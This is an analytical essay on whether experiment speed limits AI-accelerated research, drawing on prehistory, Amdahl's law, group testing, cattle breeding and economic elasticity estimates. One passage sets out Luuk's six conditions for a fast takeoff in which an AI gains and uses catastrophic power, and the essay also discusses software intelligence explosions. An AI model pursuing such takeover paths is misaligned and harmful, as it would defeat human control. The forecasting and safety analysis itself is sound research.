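Islands reduce this problem because the sea limits contact. One of the two favourable studies, by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd in 2010, compared the fishing tools of ten Oceanian societies. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds, which is between five and six times as many tools for a population 250 times larger. Societies with more contact with other islands also seemed to have more kinds of tool. Vaesen and colleagues object that larger societies have more specialists, whose extra practice could produce the same pattern. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found a similar relationship in 40 farming and herding groups, where population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools.

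Laboratory results are mixed as well. In 2013 Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they learned to make an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved their designs more often, and were more likely to keep making both objects. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* cites other experiments in which larger or partly connected groups accumulated more. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes flew further over the generations when people could copy one earlier plane, but not when they could copy two or four. The extra designs may have been too much for them to remember.

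Population size probably mattered, but the evidence for this is stronger for farming societies than for hunter-gatherers. This weakens the case that small populations alone explain why technology advanced so slowly in the long period before farming.

### Climate and brains

Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible during the last Ice Age. The climate was dry and could change drastically within decades, and the air held about a third less carbon dioxide than later, which slowed plant growth. Around 11,600 years ago the climate became warmer, wetter and much steadier. Within a few thousand years, people in several parts of the world independently began farming, as this explanation predicts.

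If the three are right, much of the long wait for farming had little to do with the speed of experiments. Even a much cleverer species might have had to wait for a better climate. But an earlier warm period, about 125,000 years ago, lasted more than ten thousand years, and archaeologists have found no sign of farming then, so a good climate was not enough by itself.

An unstable climate might even have encouraged other inventions. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population density does, perhaps because people in risky places need more specialised equipment. The climate could have delayed farming while pushing people to improve their hunting tools, so it cannot easily explain slow progress in all technology.

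Neubauer and colleagues found that the brain reached its present shape only after the earlier warm period, which could explain why people did not farm then. But if the new shape produced modern abilities, those abilities should have had lasting effects. *The acheulean handaxe* notes that many signs of modern behaviour appeared at African sites between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and came back later. People presumably did not lose the improved brains and then regain them. Small groups dying out or forgetting their skills would better explain the pattern, though genetic estimates of population size do not clearly support that idea either.

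### What changed after 1600

Physical processes have not become faster in the last few centuries. Iron melts at the same temperature as it did in the Iron Age, and wheat still needs a season to grow. Yet people learned far more about nature in the 400 years after 1600 than in the thousands of years before. If the speed of physical processes had been the only limit, people should have learned much more in the earlier period, because it had time for many more experiments in sequence. Farmers had gathered some ten thousand harvests by 1600, and have gathered only a few hundred since.

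Defenders of the sceptical argument can reply that better instruments made experiments faster, even though the natural processes they studied did not speed up. Iron gains weight as it rusts, which might take months to notice with a crude balance but could be measured in a day with a precise one. Telescopes, thermometers, air pumps and accurate clocks all let people detect effects that had been too small or too brief to notice. Earlier craftsmen had made these instruments possible through centuries of trial and error with glass and metal. Henrich similarly points out that steam engines came before the science of thermodynamics, which engineers then used to improve the engines.

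This is a good reply. It means we can't judge how long an experiment takes from the speed of the process alone, and that some fast modern experiments were possible only after a long series of steps that had to happen in order. An AI that started with today's instruments would not have to repeat those steps, but if it needed a new kind of instrument, someone would have to build it first.

The reply does not cover discoveries that needed no new instruments. Over eight growing seasons, from 1856 to 1863, Gregor Mendel worked out the basic rules of heredity by crossing pea plants and counting the offspring, using about 28,000 plants in all. People had been growing peas for about ten thousand years, and could have done the same experiment with their fingers, some small bags to keep out insects, and a way of keeping count. They lacked a reason to cross plants that differed in one clear trait and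 compare the numbers over generations. Mendel published his results in 1866, and most biologists ignored them until 1900. The experiment needed at least several years for the plants to grow, but that was far less time than people took to think of it, and less than biologists took to notice the results.

Other changes after 1600 included more educated people, wider use of printing, and new scientific societies and journals. Each reduced the loss of knowledge or increased the number of people working on a problem. We can't tell from the timing how much each contributed, but the timing rules out a purely physical explanation.

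### Whether the limits were biological

A common response to this history is that the limits on human knowledge were mostly biological and would not apply to a machine. People sleep, learn less easily as they age, and die. No one lives long enough to learn everything, so people have to specialise and then spend years teaching their successors. They also cannot copy a trained mind. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that humans needed to learn from each other so much because their brains were small and their lives short. An AI could have a larger memory and would not have to die, although it would still have reason to learn what humans already know.

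The opposing view is that humans gained so much because they were the first species to accumulate culture at all, a step that Vinding says AI cannot repeat. An AI that accumulated knowledge somewhat faster than people would then be a valuable addition to the human economy, but would not build a separate civilisation that quickly left ours behind. Even if Vinding is right about that step, this conclusion depends on AI being only slightly better than people at accumulating knowledge, and the argument includes no reason to expect that.

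The evidence from prehistory favours the biological reply on some points. In Henrich's model, skills decline because copies are usually worse than the original. Software can be copied exactly, so α, the model's measure of copying loss, would be zero, and even a very small group would keep everything it knew. Exact copying would have prevented any losses in Tasmania and Africa. A large memory would also help if the paper-plane makers did worse because they had too many designs to remember.

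But some of the limits were physical, rather than biological or a matter of copying. An AI couldn't have made the Ice Age climate steadier either, and it would have had to wait for its six harvests. Other limits were partly social. Biologists in 1866 could have understood Mendel's paper, but most of them ignored it.

Exact copying could also have a drawback. In Henrich's model, a group improves only when someone does better than the person they copied, so the group needs variation as well as faithful copying. Thousands of identical AIs might share a blind spot, much like the students who inherited a one-sided theory of the wheel, and none of their experiments would test what they had overlooked. Their developers could reduce this risk by training different models or telling copies to pursue rival theories, which is easier than finding thousands of people who think differently.

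## How much many fast copies could compress research

Thinking faster or running more copies would not make any single experiment finish sooner. How much they would speed up research depends on how much of the work consists of waiting for results, and on how many experiments have to be run one after another.

### Faster thinking

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

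speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that if a share p of the work gets s times faster, the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes.

Suppose a project takes people ten years, of which they spend eight thinking and two waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in about three days but still waits two years, so the project goes about five times faster. Thinking a million times faster would save at most another three days.

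The AI might also use its extra thinking to design better experiments, with methods like those Yudkowsky and Soares list. If this cut the waiting to six months, the project would go about twenty times faster.

| Speed of thinking | Speed-up with two years of waiting | Speed-up with six months of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 times human | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 times human | 5.0 | 19.7 |

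Quicker experiments make the human project only 1.2 times as fast, but they make the AI's project almost four times as fast. An AI would therefore have a strong reason to look for quicker experiments, and plenty of capacity to do so, while people who spend most of their time thinking have little reason to look. Even if the better designs required ten times as much thinking in total, that thinking would take the AI only a month, and its project would still be 17 times as fast as the original human one.

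The split of eight years to two is invented, and real projects vary widely. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to science and lists delays that better thinking does little to shorten, such as collecting samples from the ocean floor, building telescopes and factories, and certifying aircraft as safe. If such delays took up 60 percent of a project, faster thinking could never make it more than 1.7 times as fast. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, adds legal agreements between universities, permission to use genetic data, peer review, and the years spent training scientists and getting them visas. An AI would still have to wait for the agreements and permissions, but its developers could copy a trained model quickly and without needing visas for the copies.

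A thousand copies can't solve every problem as quickly as one mind that thinks a thousand times faster. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives examples, including predicting the behaviour of some physical systems, in which each step of the calculation depends on the one before, so adding processors helps very little. Copies are better suited to doing more work in the same time, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* attributes to Gustafson's law, the usual counterpoint to Amdahl's law. With enough laboratories, fast copies could run a thousand of these ten-year projects side by side and finish them all in just over two years.

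### One good candidate among 1,024

The number of experiments that must be done one after another often depends on how researchers plan them. Suppose one of 1,024 chemical compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a month. Testing the compounds one at a time would take about 43 years on average, and 85 years at worst. With 1,024 sets of equipment and enough copies of an AI to run them, all the tests could happen in the same month.

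Mixing the compounds makes most of that equipment unnecessary. The researchers can first test a mixture of 512 compounds. If it kills the bacterium, the good compound is in the mixture, and if not, it is among the other 512. They keep halving the remaining group this way, and after ten months only one compound is left.

They can also do all ten tests in one month. They number the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare one mixture for each digit, containing every compound that has a 1 in that place. If a mixture works, that digit of the good compound's number is 1, and if it doesn't, the digit is 0. With eight compounds, three mixtures would be enough. If the good one is compound 5, which is 101 in binary, the mixtures for the first and last digits work and the middle one does not.

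| Method | Tests | Sets of equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 512 on average | 1 | 43 years on average |
| All separately, at once | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 month |
| 32 mixtures of 32, then each compound in the mixture that worked | 64 | 32 | 2 months |
| Repeated halving | 10 | 1 | 10 months |
| Ten mixtures, at once | 10 | 10 | 1 month |

None of this takes superhuman intelligence. Robert Dorfman proposed the two-month method in 1943 to screen American soldiers for syphilis (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, *Group Testing*, 2019). An AI would gain only where people have not found such a method or have not bothered to use it.

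No method can guarantee success with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible sets of results, too few to tell 1,024 compounds apart. If each test had four distinguishable results, five tests could be enough.

Aldridge and colleagues also report that in very large searches with error-free tests, two rounds of pooled tests can do almost as well as any number of rounds, as long as good candidates are rare and the searcher accepts a small risk of error. Many copies working in parallel may therefore need only two rounds for some searches that people carry out as a long series of steps.

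The one-month plan works only if exactly one compound is good. In the smaller example, suppose that compounds 1 and 4, or 001 and 100 in binary, both kill the bacterium. The mixtures for the first and last digits would both work, pointing to compound 5, which is useless. Testing compound 5 alone would reveal the mistake but take another month. Repeated halving is slower because the tests run one after another, but it is more reliable when there are surprises like this. It would still find a good compound, since it always continues with a half that contains one.

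Random errors mostly increase the amount of equipment needed. If each of ten tests has a 5 percent chance of giving the wrong result, all ten are right only 60 percent of the time. Running each test three times and accepting the majority result raises this to 93 percent. This takes thirty tests instead of ten, but they can all still run in the same month.

Interactions between the compounds are harder to handle. One compound may block the effect of another, or a mixture of 512 may dilute the effective one until it no longer works. If the bacterium dies only when two particular compounds are present together, halving the mixture can separate them at the first step, and the search then continues among compounds that do nothing on their own. Many things, such as bridge designs and surgical techniques, can't be combined by the hundreds in a single test at all.

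### When each step needs the one before

In the search among compounds, each step needs only the result of the previous one, and a planner can prepare for every possible result. Planning for ten yes-or-no tests in a row means preparing 1,023 tests, because each result leads to a different next test. A large laboratory could run them all at once. Twenty steps would take more than a million tests, so running every possible test soon becomes impractical, but it can shorten a chain by a few steps.

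Research steps can't run in parallel when each needs the physical product of the one before. A cattle breeder chooses the best calves, waits for them to grow up, mates them and chooses again. Faster thinking can improve the choice, and more barns can hold more calves, but each generation still has to mature before the next can be born. Studies of ageing face the same problem within a single animal, because researchers have to wait for treated mice to grow old.

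A substitute measurement can shorten such a chain. For decades, the best evidence about a dairy bull's value was how much milk his daughters gave, so breeders had to wait for the daughters to be born, grow up and have calves. In 2009 the United States introduced official ratings based on DNA, which allow breeders to judge a bull while he is still young. Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, report that the value of marketed Holstein bulls has since risen by $85 a year on average, compared with $40 in 2005 to 2009. They attribute the doubling mainly to halving the time between generations. The DNA ratings may not explain all of the increase, since the yearly gain had already tripled from $13 in 2000 to 2004.

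*Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds* reports that the average age of American sires in one line of breeding fell from seven years to less than two and a half. Ten generations that once took 70 years would now take about 25. The age can't fall much further because, as Wiggans and Carrillo note, the parents of bulls are now almost as young as biology allows.

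Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, found that the time between generations in three French breeds fell by a factor of 1.7 to 2, while yearly improvement rose by only 33 to 71 percent. Improvement per generation therefore fell by 10 to 33 percent, perhaps partly because rating a young bull from his DNA is less accurate than rating him from the records of many daughters.

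The substitute also depends on the slow measurement it replaces. Breeders could interpret the DNA only because they already had milk records for many related animals. They still have to collect new records, because the links between DNA markers and useful genes weaken as chromosomes recombine. A substitute therefore works best where researchers already have many slow measurements to check it against, and helps much less with the first drug of a new kind.

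Technology companies replace slow tests with faster substitutes wherever they can. *the power of high speed stupidity*, an essay by a former Facebook product manager, describes how chip designers simulate their designs before making anything, and how developers of large AI models try out ideas on tiny ones that train in seconds or minutes. Facebook's programmers could check a change against old data in minutes, while a test on real users took one or two weeks. According to the essay, however, simple measures such as time spent on a site can hide social harm that takes longer to appear.

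The length of each step matters most in a process that feeds on itself, such as an AI designing a better AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth that would reach infinity in a finite time depends more on shortening each round than on gaining more from it. If successive rounds take a year, six months, three months and so on, any number of them fit into two years, but if every round takes at least two years, at most five fit into a decade.

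### Luuk's model

Luuk's model, in which β is an agent's chance of going straight to a useful hypothesis and r is the share of hypotheses that are useful, puts a much stricter limit on what intelligence can add. An agent with the higher intelligence, βh, reaches its next useful hypothesis M times faster than one with the lower intelligence, βl:

M = [βh + (1 − βh)r] ÷ [βl + (1 − βl)r]

If βh is 0.9 and βl is 0.1, M depends on how many of the hypotheses are useful. When half are useful, M is 0.95 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.7. When one in a hundred is useful, M is 0.901 ÷ 0.109, or about 8.3, close to its limit of βh/βl, which is nine.

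Luuk tested the formula in simulated worlds with 100 potentially useful hypotheses and up to 900 useless ones. Agents could test some hypotheses only after confirming others, and a hypothesis's value could depend on which others an agent had adopted. In two of the six scenarios, ten important hypotheses also needed approval, which made testing them take 20 times as long in the digital scenario and five times as long in the physical one. Luuk ran each scenario 100 times at each of five levels of β, and measured how long agents took to find every improvement they could reach.

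| Scenario | Known at start | Useless hypotheses | Time per test | Total time, β = 0.1 | Total time, β = 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 1 | 22 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 300 | 1 | 98 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 900 | 1 | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with approvals | 10% | 900 | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 900 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
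| Physical with approvals | 10% | 900 | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Adding 300 useless hypotheses to the easiest scenario made the weaker agent more than four times slower but hardly affected the stronger one. Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a sudden takeover, because intelligence gives a large advantage only when most hypotheses are useless, and testing them in the physical world takes a long time. Luuk accepts that the dilemma doesn't apply to the digital scenario, where an agent can have a large advantage and also finish quickly.

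Approvals made the stronger agent almost five times slower in the digital scenario, and the weaker one only 1.6 times slower. Luuk concludes that such checks disproportionately restrain superintelligent agents. This is true in relative terms, but the approvals delayed the weaker agent by more time, 56 units compared with 41. Amdahl's law explains why the stronger agent still slowed by a larger factor: a delay that nobody can shorten takes up a larger share of a fast agent's time.

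The units in the table have no fixed length. In the physical scenario, the stronger agent needed about ten tests and the weaker one about 88. If each test takes a month, the stronger agent needs about ten months and the weaker one more than seven years. If each test takes two years, even the stronger agent needs about twenty years. So we can't tell from the simulations whether physical research by an AI would be slow by human standards.

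Luuk uses the scenarios to examine six conditions that would together be enough for a fast takeoff, in which an AI gains the power to cause a catastrophe and uses it within minutes to a couple of weeks:

- T1: A superintelligent AI exists.
- T2: It either has enough knowledge already or lacks some.
- T3: If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
- T4: It quickly turns its knowledge into control over systems that could cause a catastrophe.
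- T5: Enough knowledge and control together make it able to cause one.
- T6: It quickly uses that ability.

Slow experiments directly interfere only with T3, and only if the AI lacks knowledge at the start. Luuk recommends limiting an AI's access to knowledge and its control over important systems more than limiting its intelligence. Luuk also counts anything that takes months as "slow", which would include an AI that needed ten months, though few governments could prepare for it in that time.

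### Where the limit comes from

In Luuk's model, intelligence affects which hypothesis an agent tests but never how long the test takes. Luuk calls this the model's strongest assumption, and defends it by pointing out that a faster method is itself a hypothesis, which someone has to test at the old speed. But every later test can then use the method. Ten 100-day tests take 1,000 days if done one after another. If researchers spent 200 days developing and checking a method that was ten times faster, they could do the ten tests in another 100 days and finish in 300. Luuk acknowledges that the simulations leave this possibility out.

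Each test in the model also settles only one hypothesis. Luuk argues that more informative tests would reduce the number needed by only a constant factor, which the limit on M already covers. The search among compounds is a counterexample. An agent with a β of 0, which has no idea which compound is good, needs about 512 tests on average if it tests them one at a time, but only ten if each test halves the remaining candidates. For a million compounds, the numbers are about 500,000 and 20, so the reduction factor grows with the number of compounds. Designing such tests takes a kind of intelligence that β does not measure.

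Luuk replies that the best possible agent, with a β of 1, already uses close to the fewest tests possible. But it does so because, in the model, it knows which hypotheses are useful before it tests any of them. A real AI would not know this, and good test design is one way it could compensate.

The agents also test one hypothesis at a time, even when several don't depend on each other. Luuk discusses parallel testing in two appendices but did not simulate it. In one, Luuk grants that if tests were cheap and fast, massive parallel trial and error would work so well that intelligence would matter much less. In the other, Luuk argues that parallel tests often can't shorten the decisive ones, such as studies of long-term effects, and that running many of them takes resources and permissions an AI might not have. Both points are reasonable, but they imply that the limit depends on equipment and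 on the length of the chain, and M includes neither.

When one hypothesis in twenty is useful, the weaker agent succeeds in 14.5 percent of its tests and the stronger one in 90.5 percent. If fifteen weaker agents each independently chose a hypothesis and they ran their tests at the same time, at least one would succeed in about 90 percent of rounds. Fifteen mediocre researchers, each with a laboratory, could therefore make their next discovery about as soon as one brilliant researcher with one laboratory.

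The limit on M thus follows mostly from how Luuk defined intelligence, and the physical scenario is slow mostly because of the time Luuk set for each test. The simulations add some information, since the ratio stayed below the limit even when hypotheses interacted and the pool shrank as agents tested it. The agents also averaged only about 9 to 12 confirmed discoveries per run, whatever their intelligence, so even with perfect choices they had to do roughly that many tests in a row. Luuk's argument is strongest for research that consists of a chain of such tests, with no quicker substitute for its steps.

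### What copies cannot share

Copies could share results almost immediately. A commenter on *the power of high speed stupidity* expects AI to develop new kinds of engine or computer chip in much less than the thirty or more years people have needed. The commenter argues that every copy would have studied every experiment's results and could choose the next experiment in under a minute.

The copies could not easily share an instrument, because a microscope examining one sample is not available for another. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. Teams of AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce these to forty. The laboratory chooses six to make, but only two fit into the instrument's schedule. Doubling the number of agents would produce more proposals, but the instrument would still measure only two materials. Better simulations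 might improve the choice of those two, if researchers had enough earlier measurements to check them against.

Materials and rare events are also constraints. Many tests use up the sample, and some samples are irreplaceable. A thousand copies could study recordings of a nearby exploding star, but they could not go back and make a measurement that no telescope made at the time.

More copies also don't guarantee more varied ideas. DeBardeleben describes a system that Pal and colleagues ran for up to 2,000 rounds to generate scientific hypotheses. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts were no longer getting further from its starting point, though it kept finding new connections among them. At some point, an experiment or a new starting point may help more than another round of thinking.

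The calculation with fifteen agents assumed that they chose hypotheses independently. Copies with the same blind spot might all choose the same hypothesis, and then fifteen tests would succeed no more often than one. Telling them to pursue different hypotheses, or using different models, would not always help. DeBardeleben warns that all the projects in a programme can look sound while resting on the same mistaken assumption, and that different models can make the same error because they learned from the same data.

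DeBardeleben's remedy is to reserve some instrument time for experiments that could prove the shared assumption wrong. In the search for a new material, reserving one of the two available measurements would leave only one for the most promising of the 10,000 candidates.

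## AI research as a test case

AI research depends on experiments about as much as biology does. Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a model will improve it, so they compare a version trained with the change to one trained without it. But these experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to divide or crops to ripen. The scarce resource is computing power, which companies can buy more of. Researchers can often get an answer sooner by using more chips, a smaller model or a more efficient program.

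This makes AI research a useful test of the sceptical argument. Experiments limit progress in the field, but no natural process sets how long they take, and AI systems already do much of the work. If many fast copies of an AI could not speed up this field by much, they would probably do no better in a field that depends on living cells. Whether they could speed up AI research also matters because an AI that improved its own software could become far more capable before it ran any experiment outside a computer.

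### Thirty copies of every employee

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, equally skilled and thinking 30 times as fast, which would multiply the amount of thinking by 900. In this scenario, computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough additional computing power to run the copies.

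Each researcher picked a real project that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much sooner the copies would have finished it. The researchers then made the same estimate for three, ten and thirty years of progress in the whole field.

Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for computing power, so extra thinkers would not speed up research enormously. They still expected the copies to learn more from the same chips. Copies could watch every run, stop failing ones early and avoid subtle mistakes, such as running an experiment that answers the wrong question. Small experiments would benefit most, because most of the effort in them goes into writing the code.

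The researchers were less sure how often small experiments could replace large ones. One gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team that tested the method only on small models might have abandoned it.

The five interviewees, who knew the work well, guessed that 900 times as much thinking would make AI progress only 2 to 20 times faster overall. Forethought warns that the interviewers found all five through their own contacts, and that the group probably represents people who expect fast progress. The scenario leaves out one thing that would reduce the speedup, since real copies would compete with experiments for the same chips. It also leaves out one that would increase it, since it assumes the copies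 are no cleverer than the employees they replace.

### What the elasticity of substitution measures

MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of a century of progress in a decade assumed that thinking and physical inputs have an elasticity of substitution of one. This elasticity, σ, measures how much buyers shift from one input to another when relative prices change. Suppose researchers' wages double while the price of computing stays the same. A company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use four times as much computing per researcher if σ is 2, and twice as much if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, because computing is then a poor replacement for researchers.

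The usual formula for combining the two inputs is:

research effort = [γ × computing^ρ + (1 − γ) × thinking^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here γ is the weight on computing. When σ is 1, the formula becomes computing^γ × thinking^(1 − γ), the form MacAskill and Moorhouse used.

Suppose that both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, and that thinking then rises to 900 while computing stays the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and effort is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/900), or just under 2. More thinking can shrink the second term to nothing, but the first term remains, so effort can never exceed 2. Other elasticities give very different results:

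| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 900 times the thinking | Effort with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 30 | No limit |
| 2 | 240 | No limit |

An elasticity below one means that a fixed supply of experiments eventually stops further acceleration, however good the thinkers are. The researchers' guesses that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster would correspond to elasticities between 0.5 and about 0.93 if progress were proportional to effort. But researchers duplicate each other's work. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for this, an elasticity of one would make progress about 13 times faster, which is also within the range. The higher guesses are therefore compatible with no ceiling.

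### An estimate borrowed from factories

The research group Epoch AI at first used an elasticity of about 0.7, which economists had estimated for American manufacturing. At that value, AI research could speed up by a factor of at most about six. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought argued that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research.

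One of Davidson's reasons is that economists measure what happens when the ratio of workers to machines changes by a factor of about two, while AI might change the ratio of thinking to computing by a factor of thousands. Most of the estimates also cover short periods. If a factory suddenly doubles its workforce, the workers get in each other's way, but managers reorganise the work over the years, and long-run estimates are closer to one. Davidson suggests that fast AIs could reorganise their research in days or weeks.

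The factory estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was a factor of six. This is also a guess, but about a difference in ability that they see at work every day.

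His best argument is that AI research can increase its own supply of experiments. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half as much computation, an AI company can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. Designing a better washing machine doesn't similarly increase the number of experiments a washing machine factory can run.

Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which gives a 10- to 30-fold speed-up in the 900-copy calculation. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. His case relies partly on his view that a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausible. He bases this view on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant thinking could do, so it adds little to the interviews, and a sceptic would not accept it.

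A commenter on the post raises a problem with using the formula. In a world with today's chips but only one slow researcher, Bob, working on AI, an economist could apply the same formula with the same weights and conclude that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only about four times faster. Real companies make progress far more than four times faster than Bob would. The maximum speedup therefore depends on how scarce thinking and computing are at the start, and the equal weights in the table are only an assumption about that scarcity.

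### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of employees, their average wage, the computing power used for research, and the price of renting chips. The elasticity is high if companies respond strongly to changes in the relative price of people and chips.

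In the baseline version, the elasticity is 2.58, so thinking can replace computing very easily. The other version counts "frontier experiments" instead of raw computing power. A frontier experiment is about as large as the company's biggest training run, so it needs more computing as models grow. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

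A simplified example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose that over some years wages double, the price of computing falls to a tenth, the largest training run grows a thousandfold, and a company spends a growing share of its budget on computing. Relative to wages, a unit of computing is now 20 times cheaper, but a frontier experiment costs 50 times more. Measured in units of computing, the company is shifting its spending towards an input that has become cheaper, which suggests that computing easily replaces people. If we count frontier experiments instead, the company is spending a growing share on something that has become much more expensive, presumably because it cannot do without those experiments.

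It is hard to tell from the data which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The baseline is also doubtful, because if it described research correctly, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed the answer. Companies may also have bought chips because larger models turned out to work better, and the baseline would wrongly count this as replacing people with computing.

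Their work is more useful for showing how the dispute depends on the elasticity. They calculate that with fixed hardware and an elasticity below one, AI progress could accelerate without limit only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. They think this is unlikely, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to start the acceleration. With an elasticity above one, progress could accelerate without limit even though ideas get harder to find, as long as they do not get harder too quickly.

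The number of experiments also depends on how small an experiment can be and still be informative. A company whose research computing is a third of its training computing cannot run even one full-size experiment. If it can learn the same thing from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run 333. Whitfill and Wu treat this fraction as constant, but an AI that was better than people at predicting large results from small ones would lower it, and so could run more useful experiments with the same computing.

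Davidson had already argued that progress does not depend on frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of frontier experiments that anyone can run has fallen over the past ten years, but he sees no sign that algorithms have improved more slowly. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, because the number of researchers also grew greatly and may have partly made up for the drop in experiments.

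Some algorithms also help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in small runs and four times as efficient in runs 100,000 times larger. Some past progress may have come from such methods becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips, and this source of progress would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson accepts that this counts against an explosion driven by software alone. He thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time. He asks them to publish the data that would show this.

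### Experiments on research itself

In a later article for Epoch AI, Whitfill and Anson Ho argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and messy historical data, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress on the question.

Ho and Whitfill's own estimates show how much depends on the missing information. They calculated the returns to research, r, where doubling research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. Once AIs do all the research, more efficient software means more AI researchers, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a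 year and a half of full automation. But Ho and Whitfill also considered a case where computing for experiments stays fixed, the elasticity is one, and computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort. Each estimate then falls to a third of its original value, between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress slows.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers different computing budgets at random and counting the useful innovations each group finds. If groups with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many, computing would be a weak constraint. Random budgets would avoid the main weakness of the company data, which is that companies with the most promising ideas may also have bought the most chips. Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in larger ones. A further experiment would separate the gains due to better training data from those due to better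 algorithms. They think a software explosion would be less likely if most of the gains came from data.

These experiments have limits of their own. Few organisations can afford to test an algorithm at the size of the largest models, because that costs as much as training one. A trial with today's researchers would also reveal little about what much smarter researchers could do with the same budget.

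### The speed of AI research in 2026

By 2026, the imagined company with 30 copies of each employee was slightly less hypothetical. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

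This figure comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index measures success on well-specified tasks, so it may overstate progress on work where success is harder to define.

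METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It is confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models does not explain the acceleration. But companies also use computing for research experiments, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to use more of it for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. Accounting for the computing used in experiments reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

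Tadepalli illustrates this with an equation in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45. To double the speed of progress with the same computing, a company would need 3.5 times as much labour. It would need only twice as much if it also doubled its research computing. If Anthropic went twice as fast by running many more experiments, its record would show that AI can make use of more experiments, but not that thinking can replace them.

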